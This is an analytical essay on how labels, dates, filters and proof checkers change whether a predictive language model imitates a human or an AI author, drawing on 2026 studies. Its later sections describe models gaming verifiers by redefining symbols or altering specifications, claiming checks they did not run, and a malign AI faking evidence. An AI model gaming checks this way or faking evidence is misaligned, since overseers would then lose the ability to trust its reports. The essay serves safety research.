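The usual way to estimate AI use in papers is to count words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore". Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, did this for 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025. They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, then extended the line to estimate how common the word would be if nobody used a model. Let $p$ be the expected share of papers with the word and $q$ the actual share. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share $\beta$ would have to satisfy

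$$\beta \ge \frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. This implies that at least 25% of all abstracts (0.17/0.67) had help from an AI. A single word gives a weak lower bound, but a large enough set of words brings the bound close to the true share, because nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them. For full papers, the estimate is 77% for all of 2025 and 89% for December.

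The standard error of the December figure is only 3 points, but the straight line becomes less trustworthy with each year after 2022, because people may pick up the words that models use often by reading them, or avoid them for fear of sounding like an AI. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, allowed for this by making three assumptions about how human vocabulary would have changed. To measure how much assistance raises the rate of these words, they used 392 papers whose authors admitted using a model. Their main estimate for astronomy in 2025 is 54%, but one of the assumptions raises it to about 80%, and other changes to the method lower it to 36%.

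Earlier estimates were much lower. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) estimated that about 10% of papers from 2024 showed signs of AI involvement, while Holzwarth and colleagues get 52% for biomedical papers from the same year. Much of the difference arises because many older studies reported only the gap $q-p$, which always underestimates the share of AI-assisted papers.

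Nearly all the astronomers who declared their use of a model said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. In biomedicine, the 2025 estimate of AI use was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere, which also suggests that much of the use is translation and polishing. A predictor should still model the author of such a paper as a human researcher, but one who used an AI for some of the copyediting. We can't tell from the word counts how many papers make claims that came from an AI.

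AIs clearly invent references more often than people do. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimated that four large collections of papers would gain 146,932 citations of non-existent works in 2025 if the trend continued to the end of the year. Many papers had a few of these citations each, so a handful of frauds can't explain them. Three of the collections hold preprints, which referees may never have read, but papers with a few untraceable references also became more common in PubMed Central, which holds mostly journal articles. Because people seldom invent references, an invented one is evidence of an AI, and a long paper with no invented references is slight evidence of a human.

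### Referees' reports and newspapers

AI may also write the peer reviews. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations of them, then applied it to later reviews for the ICLR conference and the journal *Nature Communications*. For ICLR, it classed 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022 as AI-written, none from 2023, 7% from 2024 and 20% from 2025. For *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, though the 2025 figure comes from only 406 reviews. One model wrote all the imitations using one prompt, so the classifier may be less accurate on reviews by other models.

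Detectors also differ in how they separate AI-polished reviews from AI-written ones. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a detector that compares a review's claims with those that AIs make about the same paper, because AIs tend to raise the same points as each other. In a sample of reviews for ICLR 2026, it classed 5% as fully AI-written and 61% as human reviews that an AI had polished. EditLens, a detector from the company behind Pangram, gave 24% and 32% for the same reviews. Sem-Detect's 5% is probably too low, because the detector found only about two thirds of the AI-written reviews in tests with unfamiliar models.

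*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) gives some support to the higher figure. Authors complained that 58 ICLR 2026 reviews were written by AI, and Pangram independently flagged 50 of them as fully AI-written. But authors mostly notice obvious cases, such as reviews with invented citations, so this agreement doesn't show how well Pangram detects subtler ones.

A peer-reviewed paper may therefore have had an AI among its referees. This needn't make the review worse, since the BMJ's human reviewers found few of the errors planted in a test of their reviewing. The "peer-reviewed" label could even become stronger evidence that a paper has few errors, though weaker evidence that a human wrote it.

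Newspapers have changed less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram to check recent articles and found that 9.1% were partly or fully AI-generated. Pangram's false-positive rate in an independent test was 0.08%, far too low to explain the result. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. An article on a newspaper's website is still about 10 times as likely to be human-written as to contain AI-generated text, but readers usually can't tell which articles are the exceptions.

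### Software

Programmers now review a great deal of AI-written code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's chief executive as saying that, by October 2024, AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google has since put the share at 75%. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves. The figures also don't show who decided what the programs should do.

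Outside estimates cover only public code. The same paper cites a study of 170,000 developers that found AI wrote about 29–30% of the Python functions from US contributors by the end of 2024. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) collected 302,600 commits (recorded changes to a program) that the researchers could attribute to a particular AI assistant, and found that their number rose sharply from mid-2025. Because it counts only these commits, it can't show AI's share of all code.

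AI-written changes also seem to survive review at least as well as human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reversed commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 32% less often than human commits. When a person fixed a bug, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This measure leaves out bugs that the agent fixed itself, and some faults in recent code may not have appeared yet. Still, it is much more plausible that AIs make fewer programming errors than people now than it was with the models of 2024. If AI code passes review as easily as human code, knowing that code was reviewed doesn't make a human author more likely.

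### Machine-checked mathematics

In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems with a 249-page manuscript and, according to Quartz (2026), complete Lean proofs of all ten. A month later it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and checking it took another 17 hours.

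On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, people edited at least one of the manuscripts for readability, so AI-written work can show signs of a human editor.

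The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722. This figure is a minimum, because few people could have read more than a fraction of the collection so soon.

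Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. He expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can estimate how often it fails.

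A Lean check doesn't always guarantee that the written proof is correct, because the code and the text can differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions than the written proof does. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

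OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and handled the checking differently for each one.

- For a 1991 conjecture about waves, it published the proof and a Lean version. The model had generated the final proof on 18 October, and the formalisation was complete the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026).
- For a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, it published the proof and Lean code. Three specialists are also checking the argument, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis, as Inc. Russia reports.
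- For a result in quantum physics, it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

### The changing value of a label

A label multiplies the odds of a human author by

$$V = \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{human})}{P(\text{label} \mid \text{AI})}.$$

In 2014, when Hales and his colleagues finished their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, no AI could have produced anything like it. A large formal proof was then excellent evidence that humans had written it.

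Suppose that one human mathematics paper in 1,000 now comes with a complete formal proof. That figure is invented, but we can use OpenAI's 42% for the AI. The value of the label is then 0.001/0.42, or about 1/420, and it reduces odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a human to 2.4 to 1, so the same label is now evidence for an AI author. If the proof is also very long and took a day to formalise, hardly any human team could have written it unaided.

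A passed check still shows that the steps are valid. But a user who asks a predictor for a long, recent formal proof, hoping for a human author, may make an AI author more likely. A short proof could still quite plausibly be human work.

Other labels have more gradually become weaker evidence that a human wrote the text. The table shows the human-to-AI odds for labelled texts, based on the shares that Shen and Wang found in reviews and Holzwarth and colleagues found in papers. The last row compares unassisted papers with AI-assisted ones, so it doesn't give the odds that a human rather than an AI wrote a paper.

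| Labelled text | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | No AI reviews found | 13 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| *Nature Communications* reviews | 290 to 1 | 57 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Biomedical papers, unassisted to assisted | 4.3 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

These odds depend on both the label's value and how common AI writing is in general. If a journal accepts AI-written manuscripts as readily as human ones, its name has a value of exactly 1, and the odds are the same as for any manuscript. If error rates stay fixed, the crossover length falls to a third of its original value when the odds drop from 1,000:1 to 10:1, and to a fifth when they drop from 1,000:1 to 4:1.

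A predictor learns these frequencies from its training data, so they may be out of date. A model trained on text up to 2023 would probably still treat a large Lean proof as human work, while a model trained on text about OpenAI's releases has good reason not to.

### Old dates and old training data

The easiest remedy is to put a date before November 2022 in the prompt. There is strong evidence that people wrote the older texts. Shen and Wang's classifier flagged almost no reviews from 2022 as AI-written. The two commercial detectors that Karr and colleagues tested flagged none of the abstracts from 2013–2015, compared with 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023–2025.

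But a document's text may be newer than its date. Saad and Ting date each astronomy paper by its first submission but take its text from the latest revision. They point out that a 2019 paper revised in 2024 can therefore contain ChatGPT's prose under a 2019 date. Developers who dated their training data this way would teach a model that texts from 2019 are occasionally written by an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues warn against wrong date tags, and even a few of them limit how much an old date can help. Suppose an AI wrote one in 1,000 of the texts with an old date. At the invented error rates of 0.05 and 0.005 a page, the crossover length is then 153 pages, however old the date is. Making such mistakes ten times rarer adds only about 51 pages.

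A false date is less of a problem in a prompt than in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues think users can put inaccurate tags in prompts as long as none appear in training, because the model should learn only how developers collected its training text. They worry more about prompts that contradict history. A prompt describing a nuclear war in 2020 conflicts with what a model learned from data up to 2022. The model may treat the text as fiction, or even infer that a deceptive AI manipulated the past. A proof dated 2019 has the same problem if everyone still considered the question unsolved in 2025. Old dates therefore suit routine work better than discoveries.

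A model trained only on old text wouldn't detect the contradiction, because its training data wouldn't cover later events. It would also assign a powerful AI only the probability that seemed reasonable at the time. OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, is close to such a model, because its developers trained it before AI-written code was common. But it was weak at programming by current standards and readily continued other people's bugs. A newer model trained on the same data might be much better, but it would still write for old versions of software and proof libraries. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting a dataset now that is large and varied enough to train good models for many years. The dataset would become more dated every year, and it would need to exclude the AI text already in circulation.

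### Removing AI text from the training data

Developers could instead keep recent text and filter out whatever an AI wrote. The model would then train on a great deal of text about AIs but none written by them, and might learn that the texts it has to predict always come from people. To find the AI text, developers could use the same detectors as conferences do. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that one track of the NeurIPS 2026 conference used Pangram to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use.

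Hubinger and colleagues object that if even a few AI-written texts remain in the training data, the rule "never predict an AI" is false for that data, and a good predictor won't learn it. They also doubt that anyone can control what a model infers about how developers chose its training text.

A filter that misses some AI text could still improve the odds that a text is human-written. Pangram flagged 97.4% of the new abstracts that an AI wrote from older papers. If AIs wrote a tenth of a collection and a filter removed that share of the AI texts and no human ones, the odds would rise from 9 to 1 to about 350 to 1. At the invented error rates, the crossover length would rise from 49 pages to 130.

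However, that assumes nobody is trying to avoid detection. Karr and colleagues also put their AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a commercial program that disguises AI text. Pangram and GPTZero then each flagged fewer than 5% of them. Against such texts, the filter in the example would leave the odds at about 9 to 1. Undisguised AI text is also becoming harder to detect. Saad and Ting estimate that the excess of telltale words in AI-assisted astronomy papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026. The AI texts that remain after filtering would also be the ones most like human writing, which are the hardest for a predictor to distinguish from it.

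Developers would also have to decide what to do with papers written with AI assistance. Removing all of them would leave only about 11% of the biomedical papers from December 2025, if the estimate is right. Keeping them would leave a lot of AI wording, and sometimes an AI's ideas, in the data. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a perfect filter could let an AI influence the data, because a sufficiently capable AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.

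### Certificates of human authorship

A certificate of human authorship is a statement that a person wrote the text, made by the author or by an organisation that has investigated. Author declarations are the simplest version. The NeurIPS track that rejected 178 submissions also asked authors to declare their use of AI.

Voluntary disclosure is unreliable. In astronomy, only 0.81% of papers from 2025 disclose the use of a model, or about one for every 66 papers that show signs of it. The absence of a disclosure is therefore almost no evidence that a paper was unassisted. It occurs in every unassisted paper and in 65 of 66 assisted ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 66/65, or about 1.015.

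An explicit statement with penalties for lying should do better. If 80% of human texts carried such a certificate and 5% of AI texts carried a false one, its value would be 16. That would add about 62 pages to the crossover length at the invented error rates. An organisation would have to investigate how people wrote their texts to get a value like that. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work. An AI can also invent drafts, so copies that an outside archive stored before late 2022 would be more convincing than files the author supplies later.

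The organisation would also have to decide how much AI help a human author may have. A certificate that forbids all AI assistance would exclude most recent biomedical papers, leaving fewer certified examples for the model. One that allows AI polishing would cover many texts in which an AI chose some of the words.

Even an honest certificate says nothing about how many errors the text contains, so it can't explain a long text without any.

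## Requests beyond what a human institution could produce

Even with an honest label, a request can demand so much that a human author is no longer believable. Hubinger and colleagues set the upper limit at "any conceivable human or group of humans", by which they mean highly capable people working under perfect conditions for a reasonable period, such as five years.

Some of the most thoroughly checked work is within this limit. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, took about 20 work-years and the seL4 kernel about 25, so four or five excellent people could in principle have done either in five years. A proof ten times the size of Flyspeck would occupy forty people for five years. Such a group is conceivable, but a predictor's output depends on how probable each explanation of the text is, and an AI author could easily be more probable than the group. The practical limit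 is therefore lower than the most that a human group could conceivably produce.

Hubinger and colleagues also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. A user can list requests from most to least likely, measure the output quality for each, and stop when it no longer improves. For spelling, the requests might be "professionally edited", "checked by three proofreaders" and "contains no errors of any kind". If the third request produces as many misspellings as the second, it has made the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the text.

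This rule works best for weak models. If a model can outperform people, its output will keep improving as the requests get stronger, and the measurements will not show when the output has passed what a human could believably have written. The researchers accept that careful conditioning works only up to some level of capability and that stronger models will need other methods. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts suggest that some models may already be near that level in parts of mathematics.

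### Longer, faster or harder

A request can exceed the human limit by asking for too much text. Any institution that leaves some errors has a crossover length, and a user can often stay below it by asking for a chapter instead of a book.

A request can also allow too little time for people to do the work. A later deadline makes human authorship more believable, but it also dates the finished text to a period with more AIs. Hubinger and colleagues note that predicting only the near future leaves less time for somebody to build a dangerous AI, but also makes a great discovery within that time less likely to be human.

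Difficulty is the hardest of the three to fix with a label. A one-page solution to a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is short enough that it could be free of errors by luck. Copyediting and refereeing can explain why it has no errors, but not how anyone had the idea. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor might infer a world in which the field is further along, so that the solution is an ordinary next step. That would make a human author more plausible, but a user can't be sure that the model will make this inference.

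### A year's work overnight

A user who wants more than one run can produce might feed the output back in. Suppose the first prompt is dated January and asks for the paper that a team will publish in December. The user pastes this paper into a second prompt, also dated January, and asks for the paper that builds on it. The second prediction then depends on how a year's research could have existed before anyone had spent a year on it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year, and each further round makes the scenario less likely still.

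A predictor that suspects an AI wrote the first paper is right. The researchers expect the improbability to stop growing once the model concludes that a predictor like itself wrote the work. They still consider this dangerous, because the model may not expect such a predictor to be aligned.

Dating the second prompt a year later removes the impossible speed but has the usual disadvantage of later dates. The user could instead read the first paper and use it to choose the next question, without presenting it as existing work, but the second team would have to rediscover whatever it needed from that paper.

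Hubinger and colleagues recommend separate runs instead, which suit a survey of known results much better than a proof in which each lemma depends on the one before. Their advice also rules out most schemes in which some copies of a model build on other copies' answers to small questions.

The earlier calculation for many short runs treated their risks as independent. But if the predictor is certain whether dangerous AIs exist in the world it is predicting, similar runs will tend to be all safe or all unsafe, so a hundred runs are about as risky as one.

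### The limit set by an AI that could fake the evidence

The possibility that a powerful AI already exists and has faked the evidence limits how far labels can move the crossover length. It also limits how improbable a prompt can safely be, because this explanation doesn't become less likely as the evidence becomes stranger. Let $q$ be the probability that the predictor gives to such an AI before it reads the prompt, and let $r$ be the probability of the evidence if there is no such AI. If the AI would always produce this evidence, the probability that it is responsible is

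$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,r}.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in 10,000. If an observation has one chance in 100 of occurring honestly, the probability that the AI faked it is 1%. That probability rises to 50% if the observation has one chance in 10,000 of occurring honestly, and to 99% if it has one chance in a million.

Reaching these values takes only a few rounds of feeding outputs back in. If a year's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing overnight without the AI producing it, one round gives a 9% probability that the AI is responsible. A second, independent round raises that probability to 99%.

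More labels can make this worse. A prize that only one human paper in 1,000 wins is good evidence against an ordinary AI author, which would seldom win it. But an AI that can fake the prize announcement will always include it, so seeing the prize multiplies the odds that such an AI, rather than a human, wrote the paper by 1,000. A user worried about faked evidence should prefer labels that are common on good human work.

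The value of $q$ depends on the model's probability estimates, not the user's. Hubinger and colleagues think that uncertainty about what other AI companies are doing could alone make $q$ quite high. The model's estimate of $r$ may also differ from the user's. For example, a user might condition on a nuclear war to remove AIs from the predicted world, but a model with enough information about international politics would assign that war an extremely low probability.

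The assumption that the AI always fakes the evidence is strong, because the AI would have to know what users ask for and have a reason to interfere. If it would fake only one such observation in 1,000, the danger starts at observations 1,000 times less likely. A malign AI has an obvious motive to plant a false solution to the alignment problem and very little reason to plant a well-edited gardening book, so this limit probably matters most for the requests with the highest stakes.

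### Finished text and hidden drafts

A request can be well within human ability and still be too hard for a model to complete in one pass. Published text seldom includes the abandoned drafts, failed proofs and long pauses behind it, so a model has to predict the result without having seen most of the work.

A well-known essay about GPT models argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A person can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, an author can make a slip without effort, but a perfect predictor would have to predict that exact slip. Authors may also spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

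A reply to the essay agreed that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but objected that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals little about what a real model learns. Human brains also try to predict sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Brains and models both have limited resources and have to use them where they help most. Predicting an author's random slips would rarely be worth the resources required, and the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to imitate the process that causes them.

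For someone who wants error-free text, the reply is probably the better guide to current models. A model with limited resources can learn what a finished paper sounds like much more easily than it can redo the months of work behind one. The order of writing also makes the task harder. Mathematicians can write the abstract once the proof works, but a model continuing from a title usually has to write the abstract first, so it states a result before it has found a proof, much as GPT-3.5 did in its supposed ARC report.

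### Written reasoning and simulated editors

Letting the model write out its reasoning before the final text restores some of the missing work. Hubinger and colleagues think this helps because it splits a hard prediction into several easier ones, which gives the model more computation overall, and because it makes the predicted author more likely to be a good reasoner.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, tested whether a model learns more from text when the thinking behind it is written out. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, insert background knowledge and reasoning steps into mathematical web pages, then trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the result. The trained model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard test, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases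 of them. Training on paraphrases therefore achieved more than two thirds of the gain, and the inserted reasoning added six points.

The inserted passages were tidy explanations, without a real author's false starts. An AI wrote them, so training on them would give a predictor more evidence that texts have AI authors. Ruan and colleagues also improved a model over three rounds using reasoning that the model had inferred itself. This removes the need for a stronger teacher but still adds AI text.

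A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model did what it wrote. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns against treating such text as the actual reasoning process. If a model writes "I have checked every step", it has predicted a sentence that careful people write, and it may not have checked anything.

Good reasoning can suggest an AI author, now that AIs reason well. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the reasoning to come from a predicted human too. But a person would divide a problem into parts that are easy for people, which may not be easy for the model. The prompt could describe people with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model, or people who have to divide the work for an AI. The first description, however, makes it more likely that the supposed people are an AI, and the second implies that AIs exist in the world the model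 is predicting.

A user could also have the model simulate the institution by predicting a draft, then an editor's corrections, then the corrected version. This helps because the draft can contain ordinary human errors, which are evidence of a human author, and the corrections explain why the final version has none. At the invented rates used earlier, each misspelling in the draft would raise the odds of a human author tenfold.

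A faithful simulation of an institution misses the same errors the institution does. Simulated BMJ reviewers would overlook most major errors, as the real ones did, and if one model simulated several reviewers, they would probably all overlook the same errors. A weak model would do worse, because it might miss errors that a real reviewer would notice.

Real feedback avoids this problem because it comes from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on how well the model can predict what a good editor would change. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process for writing verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Claude Code drafts the specification, program and proof, then revises them using the checker's error messages, test results and human review.

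Such feedback can also be misleadingly narrow. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) points out that Lean reports whether each step works, but the problems caused by dividing a proof badly may appear only many steps later. A human mathematician might notice the poor plan much earlier.

### Claiming a check and running one

Only running Lean on the output establishes whether the proof's steps are valid, even if the prompt includes the words "Lean has accepted this proof."

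Running a real check on a model's samples doesn't ensure that the ones that pass imitate human authors, though. Suppose 99% of the samples imitate human authors and 1% imitate an AI. Suppose the human-like samples pass the check 1% of the time and the AI-like ones 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 samples, 99 human-like ones and 90 AI-like ones pass, so about 48% of the accepted samples imitate an AI.

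By discarding the failed proofs, the user has kept the authors who were most likely to succeed. A predictor would favor the same authors if it were given a believable claim that the proof was correct, but here the user never made that claim. The next table shows how this effect depends on the difficulty of the task. The numbers are invented, and 1% of the samples imitate an AI in every row.

| Human-like samples that pass | AI-like samples that pass | Average attempts per accepted sample | Accepted samples that imitate an AI |
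|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 9 | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 53 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 111 | 89% |

Pass rates as low as 1% are realistic for hard problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had models try the same problem many times, and for some problems at most one sample in 100 was correct. The gap in pass rates between AI-like samples and the others is more speculative, because a model can't prove more than its own ability allows, whoever it imitates. If the model is weak, the AI-like samples may pass hardly more often than the others, and the check will then do little to select for them.

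Adding a label to a real check can reduce the share of AI-like samples among those accepted. If the label makes a human author 100 times more likely before sampling begins, that share falls from 48% to about 0.9% in the third row. Letting the model repair rejected work also reduces the share if it brings the two pass rates closer together.

Training on accepted samples has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model until its samples match the accepted ones in the original example, so that 48% imitate an AI, then applies the same check again. If the pass rates stay the same, about 99% of the newly accepted samples will imitate an AI. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* notes that a proof checker's verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which would repeat this kind of selection many times. Hubinger and colleagues consider fine-tuning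 on selected outputs especially risky because no ordinary way of collecting text would have produced such a dataset.

### When the checker can be wrong

Most checks also accept some bad work. Let $\alpha$ be the share of samples that are truly correct and $\epsilon$ the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect one. The share of accepted samples that are incorrect is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

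If $\epsilon$ is 1%, this is about 1% when half of the samples are correct, 50% when one in 100 is, and 91% when one in 1,000 is. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this formula and reports the same pattern in real mathematical answers, where false passes were more common on problems that needed more attempts.

More attempts can't solve the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that repeated sampling doesn't change the chance of a false pass, so accuracy is limited however much computing the user pays for. Weaker models also had more false passes on programming problems whose tests covered only some cases. When the analysis included a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

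A user who needs hundreds of attempts to get one accepted text has reason to suspect that the text is wrong in a way the check doesn't detect, or that it comes from a predicted author much more capable than the others.

### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

The strongest argument for real checks is that a sound check works regardless of who the author is. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that people can easily check a proof without knowing whether the AI that wrote it is aligned. They propose having AIs write programs along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and building hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI.

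*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from programs to their effects on the world. The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone understands its inner workings.

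This argument has become more practical as AIs have got better at writing proofs. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes a system that produced verified Lean proofs for 62.3% of 77 programming tasks. *Programme Thesis, Simply Stated*, from the British government research agency ARIA, argues that verification urgently needs to improve because an hour's output from AI agents can now exceed what a team of programmers once took months to produce.

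Hubinger and colleagues doubt both the specifications and the checks, and they mostly assume that it is always fatal to read a model's prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write. That assumption seems too strict for a short proof from a weak model, but it is a reasonable precaution for persuasive prose from a strong one.

Recent tests support their concern about weaknesses in the check. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) had to block several ways for models to pass without solving the task, including commands that make the checker accept a gap and changes to the specification. *Vero* (2026) describes a test in which the grader must decide whether an AI has verified a program or "merely arranged for the checker to agree with it". One trick is to redefine a symbol such as "≤" so that every statement containing it is trivially true. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof,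 but the statement would no longer mean what a reader thinks.

Automatic tools catch only some of these problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes programs that search Lean statements for common hazards, such as subtraction that stops at zero. The programs can't check whether a statement captures the intended mathematics. Language models can help with that, but people still have to confirm their answers.

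Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifying effects on the world is even harder. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model how people act on advice. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If that model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps guarantees safety with a probability of only about 37%. The researchers reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them openly.

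Tegmark and Omohundro have the stronger argument for narrow tasks. Their example is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to specify, although the verified systems described earlier had faults in the code around the proved parts. Mathematics allows even more caution. A user who writes the theorem's statement and only needs to know whether it is true can check the proof with one or two kernels and delete it unread, so the proof's author has no opportunity to persuade anyone. But a user who wants a program has to run it, so an untrusted author still controls whatever the specification leaves open, such as how long the program takes or what it writes to a log.
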